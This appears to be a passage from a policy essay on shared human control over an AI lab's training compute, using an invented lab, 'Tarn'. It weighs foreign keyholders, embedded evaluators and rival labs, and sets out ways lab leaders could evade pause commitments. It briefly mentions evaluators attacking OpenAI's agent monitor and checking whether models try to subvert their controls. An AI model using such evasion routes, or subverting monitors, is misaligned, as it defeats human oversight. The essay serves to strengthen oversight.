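The other devices were designed to protect a company from its government, so they would need changes before they could protect the public from the company. An expropriation would be in the news within hours, and the foreign governments could respond to it, but they would probably never hear about a bad test result at Tarn unless an evaluator or engineer sent it to them.

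Their financial interests would also discourage them from stopping training. Bostrom wants foreign governments and wealthy individuals to own shares because owners will defend the company's property, but those owners would lose money if training stopped. A foreign keyholder for a safety promise should therefore own no shares in the lab, and preferably should not be hoping for another data center.

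The number of countries needed to stop the machines would have to change too. A company that fears blackmail wants that number to be high, and Bostrom's example sets it at six out of nine. If six governments had to agree that an ambiguous test justified a pause, Tarn's run would probably finish first. If the machines instead needed messages from seven of the nine countries to keep running, any three could stop them. That would make a real stop more likely, but it would also let three countries with a trade grievance blackmail the lab. A lab could limit this risk by allowing countries to withhold their messages only after its own keyholders had refused consent.

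Placing data centers abroad gives much less precise control than the signed messages. Suppose Tarn spread its million H100 equivalents equally over five countries, and the slow links between them didn't matter. Its run needs 500,000. If one or two hosts shut their sites down on day 40, Tarn could still finish on time by taking compute away from its customers. If three did, the remaining 60 days of work would take 75 days, and if four did, 150. Seizing buildings would at most slow the run unless all five hosts acted together.

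But foreign keyholders would have an advantage over both Tarn's staff and American police, because the US president could not dismiss them. If Canada, Japan and Norway each held a key, they might still give in, since the United States could threaten their trade or their supply of chips. But it would have to threaten several governments at once, and at least one of them might disclose the threat publicly.

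### Who really controls an overseas site?

A country doesn't necessarily control the data centers on its land. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the money invested, which the researchers used as a rough measure of computing capacity. For projects reported to involve AI, the American share of investment was 56%. Companies from the host country operated only 11% of the total by value.

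These figures are approximate because the researchers could not identify any operator for projects worth 36% of the total, and public reports leave out a lot, especially about projects in China. Governments can claim authority over their own territory and over their companies' conduct abroad. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have passed laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it. Turning such a claim into control depends on the government's power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the countries.

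An American operator would limit a foreign keyholder's access to information more than its ability to shut a site down. If an American cloud company runs Tarn's site C, in the second country, that country's police can still enter and open the breakers, even if the US government objects. But the company owns the records of what the machines are doing and may refuse to share them. The US government could also order the company to suspend Tarn's account at site C. A foreign site therefore makes Tarn's machines harder for the US government to capture and use, which was Bostrom's main purpose, but does not put them beyond its reach.

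Redwood Research argues that a frontier lab probably couldn't leave the United States, which further limits the use of foreign hosts. Besides blocking chip exports, the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law meant for threats from abroad, to block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Opening a large site overseas almost always involves such transactions. Washington could also press chipmakers to stop supplying the lab, and most of the world's big banks would refuse to serve it because they want to keep doing business in America.

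The essay is about a whole company leaving, and the government tolerates some foreign sites, such as OpenAI's in the United Arab Emirates. But the essay predicts that even a gradual departure would provoke a strong reaction. If a lab announced that it was moving half its compute abroad so that foreign governments could stop it, officials would probably see the move as a gradual departure. They might object even more to foreign-held keys for data centers in the United States, since a court has already let the Pentagon treat a supplier's own restrictions as a security risk.

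The same powers also help shared control, because they make it hard for Tarn's leaders to respond to a lock on site A by shipping the chips to a more permissive country. The US government would have its own reasons to stop them, even if it did not care about Tarn's promise.

Foreign sites also create more places from which someone could steal a model. If Tarn serves customers from sites in five countries, it needs a working copy of the weights in each. If each site had a 2% chance of theft per year (an invented figure) and the sites failed independently, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10% a year. The risk would be higher where the thief might be the host government, whose officers could already enter the building. Bostrom acknowledges the problem only by saying that dispersal should go as far as security permits. A country that holds a key to a site elsewhere poses less risk,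 because it can withhold a message without having access to any weights, so foreign governments would probably be more useful holding keys than hosting sites.

### The evaluators who moved in

Outside evaluators have the knowledge that cloud providers and foreign governments lack. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the first step of his plan was to let independent evaluators work inside the labs. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

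Anthropic acted first. By October 15, six METR employees had desks, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to the redactions.

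OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued the company that same week over what he called a "loss of control". The table shows the main arrangements at the two labs.

| Evaluator and lab | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
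| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | Some information off limits; Anthropic can redact |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models try to subvert their controls; six people for four months | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
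| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, within agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own tests of its models' behavior | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge, because none of the evaluators had an employee's level of access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, trade secrecy or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Apollo can publish what those employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.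 If an engineer described a bad result that OpenAI declined to confirm and Apollo couldn't establish independently, Apollo could tell the public only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

Apollo Research did keep some important rights. OpenAI agreed not to demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can also explain the limits of its work, a right that *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes as essential. This right lets an evaluator who can't publish evidence at least tell readers that the evidence is missing.

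In October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. On November 5 it published its most ambitious assessment, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

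### Knowing is not the same as stopping

None of the reported terms at either lab lets an evaluator stop a training run. Evaluators raise p, the chance that others notice a broken promise, but barely change K, the difficulty of retaking control.

The evidence an evaluator can publish matters nearly as much as the evidence it can see. In the earlier example, the leaders' gain from breaking the promise (G) was 100, and their loss if others noticed (L) was 200. If evaluators raise p, the chance that others notice, from 0.3 to 0.8, the expected loss rises from 60 to 160, and the leaders keep their promise. But if heavy redactions let the leaders dispute the finding, L might fall to 100. The expected loss would then be 80, and they would break the promise. A lock that made K equal to 50 would bring the total to 130, enough to stop them again.

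Published reports may also come too late. In mid-October SecureBio was still reviewing a chapter of a report from August. If a bad test result came in on day 40 of Tarn's run and the evaluators took two months to publish it, the report would appear at about the time the run ended. Evaluators could warn the board privately much sooner, but the board might agree with the leaders.

According to Clubic, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice, and in the worst case the authorities can close the bank. METR's staff, by contrast, are at Anthropic's offices by invitation and can only publish.

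A lab could give its evaluators that missing power by requiring their signature for its largest runs. They would be better informed than any other outside keyholder. Anthropic says that evaluators should own no stock in the lab and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Reuters reports that experts are concerned that labs choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that blocked a run might not be invited back. Tarn could reduce this pressure by giving evaluators the same protection from dismissal as staff keyholders. Employees might also become more guarded around evaluators who could halt their work, which would leave the evaluators less informed, since they learn much of what they know by talking to staff.

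One organization could also hold keys at several labs. METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it held a key at each, it could apply the same standard to both and stop both at once, which would partly answer the objection that a careful lab that pauses alone merely falls behind. However, a single small nonprofit could then halt two of the world's leading AI developers, and it would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to bribe, sue or hack a keyholder. Anthropic also keeps METR's team so separate that METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work. The people deciding about one lab might therefore know nothing about the other.

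The auditors promised in the White House accord could take on the more modest task of checking that Tarn's scheduler rejects unsigned jobs, that the signing keys are where they should be and that nobody has quietly changed the software. They could do this without judging whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI says it has committed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, and those assessments could easily cover a lock on its compute if it had one. But the accord gives auditors no power over the machines, and companies can leave it.

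### Rivals and an international project

Rival labs understand test results as well as anyone, and they have a strong reason to object if a competitor breaks a promise to pause. ARCHES suggested that rivals could exchange control of their computing facilities for this reason. No labs are known to have done this. Anthropic rents compute from Google and SpaceX, which both develop competing models, but it has no corresponding power over their compute.

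Suppose Tarn and an equally large competitor, Heron, each held a key to the other's biggest site. If Heron stopped Tarn without good reason, Tarn could stop Heron in return, and each would waste about $14 million of hardware a day. That would discourage frivolous refusals between equals. But if Heron were far behind, or had a site that Tarn couldn't stop, it would have less to lose. The two could also agree to approve each other's runs regardless of the test results, which would be the most profitable outcome for both.

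Three labs could be arranged in a circle, each holding a key to the next one's site, so no two could trade favors directly. But a lab that was stopped unfairly couldn't retaliate against the lab responsible, and all three might still agree to be lenient with one another. Rivals would probably work better as a minority on a panel, where they could report concerns but couldn't approve or block a run alone. Antitrust lawyers would still worry about what the labs learned from each other's requests.

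An international project would go further and put the machines under joint ownership. Bostrom considers two models. One is CERN, the European physics laboratory, which is a joint project of many governments. The other is Intelsat, which built a worldwide satellite network under a treaty. Its members' votes depended largely on how much they had invested in the network and used it, but one tier of its two-tier board gave each country one vote. A keyholder panel could similarly require both the main funders and a majority of countries to approve a run.

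He expects a joint AI project to be slow to set up, and he worries that spies would find it easy to join a staff drawn from all over the world. The project also wouldn't stop competitors by itself, just as Intelsat didn't stop the Soviet Union from building a rival network. It might also break its own safety commitments, because its director would have engineers, deadlines and a budget to manage and could be tempted to decide that a threshold had not quite been reached. The project's own compute would therefore need keyholders too.

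No outside body has both the knowledge to judge a run and the power to stop it, so a lab might combine several. At Tarn, evaluators could read the test results and vote on the panel, and cloud companies could carry out the panel's refusals at sites B and C. Two or three foreign governments could hold keys that the president can't take away. Site A would still need its own lock. The ratings below are rough judgments that assume each keyholder acts alone.

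| Outside keyholder | Independence | Knowledge | Speed | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Low; many sell to, invest in or compete with the lab | Moderate; can see how much compute a job uses and perhaps what kind of job it is, but not test results | Seconds to minutes once they decide | High; from the lab as a customer and from their home government |
| Foreign hosts | High from the lab's home government; lower from the lab if they own shares or want investment | Low unless someone sends them the results | Minutes with officers on site; otherwise until the last signed message expires | Moderate; from threats over trade, chips and investment |
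| Independent bodies | Moderate; may own no shares, but labs choose them | High with access like an employee's | Weeks or months for a public report; minutes if they had a key | Moderate to high; from loss of access, lawsuits and lack of funds |

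## How could safety commitments be evaded or outgrown while the arrangement stands?

Suppose Tarn adopts a scheme that works as designed. Large training runs at site A need signatures from four of five keyholders, all five are honest, and the lock on the circuit breakers holds. Tarn's leaders could still break their promise to pause by training somewhere else, keeping the keyholders uninformed, arguing that the trigger does not apply, or gradually weakening the rules.

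### Work that moves outside the scheme

If the keyholders control only site A, Tarn's leaders can use the other 400,000 H100 equivalents as they like. In the earlier example, they moved a stopped run to sites B and C and had to cut off customers. Leaders who planned ahead could avoid this by training at B and C from the first day and serving all their customers from site A, since serving customers doesn't need the keyholders' consent. The run needs 500,000 H100 equivalents for 100 days, so it would take 125 days on 400,000, ignoring the slow links between the sites. The lock on 60% of the compute would therefore delay the leaders by only 25 days. The keyholders might wonder why site A had stopped training models, but they could do nothing about it.

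New purchases can leave more of Tarn's compute uncovered. If Tarn doubled its compute every year and put all the new chips at uncovered sites, site A's share would fall from 60% to 30% in one year and 15% in two. The scheme therefore has to cover everything that Tarn owns, rents or can direct through another company, and each new site has to join before it runs its first job. Otherwise the leaders could lease a site through a new subsidiary, or license a half-trained model to a firm that never made the safety commitments.

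The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, warns that developers could rent data centers in other jurisdictions to evade controls that depend on tracking chips. It describes a possible remedy in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and a cloud company would check that notice before granting access to large amounts of compute. If cloud companies also had to check for the keyholders' signatures, Tarn could not avoid the signature requirement by switching suppliers, but only a law could bind suppliers that have no contract with Tarn. How far these checks should reach is unsettled. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question which computing resources governments would have to monitor after an international halt.

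Copies of the weights could also help leaders evade a stop. Tarn needs backups in case of a fire, and working copies wherever it serves customers. If training were stopped on day 40, leaders with a backup of the half-trained model could finish it at sites B and C in 75 days, rather than starting again and taking 125. The keyholders could remove that 50-day advantage by splitting the key that decrypts the backups among themselves.

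Keyholders can enforce a promise not to train a model more reliably than a promise to stop using one that Tarn has already distributed, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. If Tarn promised to stop using a model and the keyholders enforced this only at site A, Tarn could break the promise by running a single copy at site B. Tarn could keep a register of copies, but nobody can prove that a register is complete.

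### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

A scheme has to define which training runs are large enough to need consent. If it sets a fixed compute threshold, developers will be able to train increasingly capable models without consent, because they keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better data.

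*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about 3 times more efficient each year. The estimate comes from the falling price of running openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the same rate to training: a run that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. At that rate, a run that fills site A today would need a third of the site in a year and a ninth of it, about 67,000 H100 equivalents, in two years.

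The time until a run fits on uncovered compute is

t = ln(C/U) / ln(g),

where C is the compute it needs now, U is the uncovered compute and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. Tarn's run needs 500,000 H100 equivalents, and site B has 200,000. With g at 3, t is 0.83 years, so site B alone could do the same run in 100 days after about ten months.

Other estimates of g range from about 2.5 to 60. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four earlier estimates and got about 2.5, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests of AI models on one scale and found that the training compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with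 an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Barnett and Scher work. It measures how fast developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing model, and depends partly on subjective weights.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Tarn's run after one year (H100e) | After two years (H100e) | Months until it fits on site B |
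|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5x | 200,000 | 80,000 | 12 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3x | 167,000 | 56,000 | 10 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 83,000 | 14,000 | 6 |
| Epoch AI | 10x | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| MIRI | 60x | 8,300 | 140 | 3 |

The higher figures may overstate what a lab could do during a pause, because some innovations help mainly when compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that very small training runs may have become only 20 times more efficient in ten years, or about 1.35 times a year, whereas an earlier study found a 22,000-fold gain overall. Using such results, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that progress is roughly half as fast when compute stays fixed, though this estimate is also for a scale far below the frontier. But Epoch AI notes that models improved over a recent year without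 much growth in training compute, so a lab would be unwise to rely on the slower rates.

The largest new runs will probably still need large sites. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, faster than several of these estimates of efficiency gains. But as efficiency improves, a run that reproduces today's best model can fall below a fixed limit. If Tarn's promise concerns a fixed danger, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, that smaller run is just as dangerous as the original.

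Tarn could make the limit fall automatically, by about 9% a month to match a threefold yearly gain. But if the limit started at a tenth of Tarn's present run, or 50,000 H100 equivalents for 100 days, it would fall to about 5,600 after two years. Tarn could then do nearly 180 runs of that size at once on its million H100 equivalents. The keyholders could not study 180 requests properly, so they would have to exempt categories of harmless work, which would give leaders a reason to describe a run as harmless.

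Efficiency could also improve faster if AI systems take over AI research. Tadepalli models a feedback loop in which AI systems doing this research reduce the compute needed to run AI, so the same chips can run more of them. Progress accelerated without any new chips or human staff in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability that such an acceleration will happen. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which might be the main bottleneck.

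In this model, the compute that matters is used to run finished AI systems, not to train new ones. If the keyholders blocked Tarn's run but left the power on, its leaders could use the idle 500,000 H100 equivalents to run AI systems as researchers, and these might find a way to do the blocked training with much less compute. Tarn should therefore specify in its promise whether a pause covers that research as well as training.

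### What keyholders can find out

To enforce a trigger, the keyholders need to know what the machines are doing and how dangerous the model is.

Measuring a chip's electricity use helps show what kind of work it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of workload. Their software distinguished between training, answering users and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

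Chips also report their own power use, but those readings pass through software the operator controls. Keyholders who distrusted Tarn's leaders would need their own sensors, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. A resident inspector or embedded evaluator could provide that at site A. At a rented site, the cloud company would have to agree to this.

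The method is also far from working across a data center. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tries to recognize training from a whole facility's power draw, but it tests its detector on simulated data for lack of real measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks an operator's declared workloads against the current a chip draws. This is closer to what keyholders need, since they would already have a description of each job they approved, but the measurements again come from an H200.

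If a 3% error rate held across sites B and C, one round of readings would mislabel about 12,000 of their 400,000 H100 equivalents. A forbidden run that used all 400,000 would still be obvious. But if efficiency rose sixfold each year, the same run would need only 14,000 in two years, and keyholders would need repeated readings to distinguish it from the errors.

| Evidence | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
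|---|---|---|
| Power use | How hard the chips are working, and probably whether they are training a model | Which model, on what data and for what purpose |
| Network traffic | Which chips are working together, and how much data leaves the site | What the data contains |
| Job records | Who started a job, its label and its size | Whether the label is accurate |
| Hardware attestation | Amount of compute, connections between chips and location, in a form that is hard to fake | Whether the model is dangerous |
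| Test reports and staff | What the model can do and what leaders know about it | Anything that nobody tested or that staff are afraid to report |

In hardware attestation, a chip cryptographically signs a report about itself, so that its owner can't easily alter the report. O'Gara and colleagues think such systems could also let auditors test a model without seeing its weights. This would be the most useful form of attestation for keyholders, because the tests could show something about how dangerous the model is. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates of how long it would take to develop hardware that rival states could trust, and they range from two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, to never. But a lab's keyholders could accept something less secure.

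For now, keyholders would mostly learn about danger from people, especially when a lab uses a model only inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that a public release produces user reports, outside research and press coverage, while internal use produces none of these. They add that a company can keep changing an internal model, so an assessment soon goes out of date. If Tarn tested its model every 20 days and a dangerous ability appeared on day 41, nobody would detect it until day 60, after nearly another fifth of the run.

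*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that labs set up a board to oversee internal use of their AI systems, have a technical team monitor that use, and limit which employees can use the most advanced systems. Before using a new system internally, labs would give selected staff and government agencies a document describing its abilities, tests and safeguards.

Tarn could go further and send every test result to the keyholders and the leaders at the same time. The weekly permission to train would lapse if a scheduled result did not arrive, so leaders would gain nothing by delaying it. Any engineer should also be able to contact the keyholders directly, because an accurate report can still leave out an experiment that worried the people who ran it.

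### Two drafts of the same promise

Even well-informed keyholders can disagree with the leaders about what a promise requires. Consider two ways to write Tarn's pause clause, both invented:

- Draft 1: Tarn will pause training if the model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon.
- Draft 2: Tarn will pause training if the model answers at least 80% of the questions correctly on a named biology test.

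On day 40 the model answers 76% of the questions correctly, up from 58% on day 20. In a small laboratory trial with a harmless microbe, amateurs who used the model completed an average of six out of ten steps, compared with four for those without it. An outside biologist finds this alarming, but Tarn's own biologist thinks the trial was too small to show anything.

Under draft 1, the leaders can argue that two extra steps are not substantial help, and the keyholders can argue that they are. Both may be sincere, and neither can prove that the other is breaking the promise. Anthropic had this trouble with its own thresholds, and laws can have it too. Kwon and Casper found that the frontier AI laws in California and New York cover internal use but do not define the key word "extensively". The European rules require a developer to reassess a model whose capabilities have materially changed, but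 let the developer decide which changes are material.

Under draft 2, the run continues because the score is below 80%, and the keyholders have no grounds to refuse consent even if the laboratory trial has alarmed all five of them. If the score keeps rising at the same rate, it will pass 80% on about day 45, but Tarn won't test again until day 60. Draft 2 can also stop a harmless run. If a model scored 82% because its training data happened to include the questions, Tarn would still have to pause.

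A third draft could use the numerical threshold to start a review and the broader standard to decide it. Training would pause if the model scored 70% or gained 15 points between tests, and would resume only if four of five keyholders concluded in writing that the model would not substantially help an amateur. Tarn's results meet both conditions for a pause, so the run would stop on day 40 and the leaders would have to persuade the keyholders to let it resume. Any two keyholders could also demand a review over other evidence, such as the laboratory trial, or over a danger that the biology test doesn't cover.

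This would cause more false alarms, each wasting about $14 million a day at site A if the whole site stopped. The keyholders would also face a difficult judgment, but the leaders would no longer be making it, and doubt would count in favor of a pause. The clause should also name an outside tester who can replace the biology test when it gets too easy or the questions leak. If the leaders could choose the replacement, they could pick a test on which the model does badly.

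### How the rules wear away

Emergency exceptions can also make a scheme ineffective, even when everyone follows the rules. Tarn might reasonably let its leaders act without the keyholders' consent during a cyberattack, for up to 14 days at a time. But if they could renew the exception freely, eight declarations in a row would cover the entire 100-day run. For decades, US presidents kept renewing the national emergency over Iran that President Carter declared in November 1979. Tarn could limit an exception to 72 hours, allow it only for work that deals with the emergency, and require the keyholders' consent to extend it.

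Approval can also become routine. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that authorizes surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists approved nearly 34,000 applications and rejected about a dozen. The judges may still have been careful. In one three-month period in 2013, their questions led to substantial changes in about a quarter of the government's requests, which an outsider could not have known from the approvals alone.

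Tarn's keyholders should therefore publish how often they ask for changes or more evidence, as well as how often they refuse. An auditor could also occasionally submit a fake request that they ought to reject. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of ordinary bags.

Gradually replacing the keyholders may be the most damaging change. Assume, as before, that each independent keyholder gives in to an improper request with probability 0.2, and that four of the five must agree. Now suppose Tarn's leaders fill each seat that becomes vacant with someone who gives in with probability 0.9.

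| Keyholders the leaders have chosen | Chance that an improper request succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 8.6% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 71% |
| 5 | 92% |

No single appointment looks like a breach, and after the first two the scheme still blocks more than 90% of improper requests. If a seat opened every six months, the leaders would choose four keyholders within two years. The remedy is to let the remaining keyholders or an outside body fill each seat, so that the leaders have no say in the selection.

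A defender of shared control can reply that all these changes leave a record. An emergency must be declared, an approval must be signed, and journalists can look into a new keyholder's career. Erosion is therefore much easier to detect than a quiet override, which may leave no record.

But detection may not deter leaders if outsiders react to each step separately. In the earlier example, the leaders gained 100 by breaking their promise and lost 200 if others noticed, so they would keep it if they were sure to be caught. Suppose instead that they weaken the scheme in five public steps, and lose only 15 for each because it looks minor. They lose 75 in total, which is less than the 100 they gain. To prevent this, an auditor could publish a yearly comparison of the current rules and keyholders with the original ones, so that critics can respond to the total change.

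Records of a change are enough when people outside the lab can understand them, can punish or reverse the change, and see the records before the dangerous run. An objection to a new keyholder in January may well succeed if the next large run starts in July, but it is much less useful if leaders can appoint someone on day 39 and ask for a signature on day 40. Tarn could publish every appointment and rule change 120 days before it takes effect, and have a deputy the leaders did not choose fill any vacancy in the meantime. Since the run takes 100 days, it would end before the lab's leaders could benefit from a change they proposed after it began.
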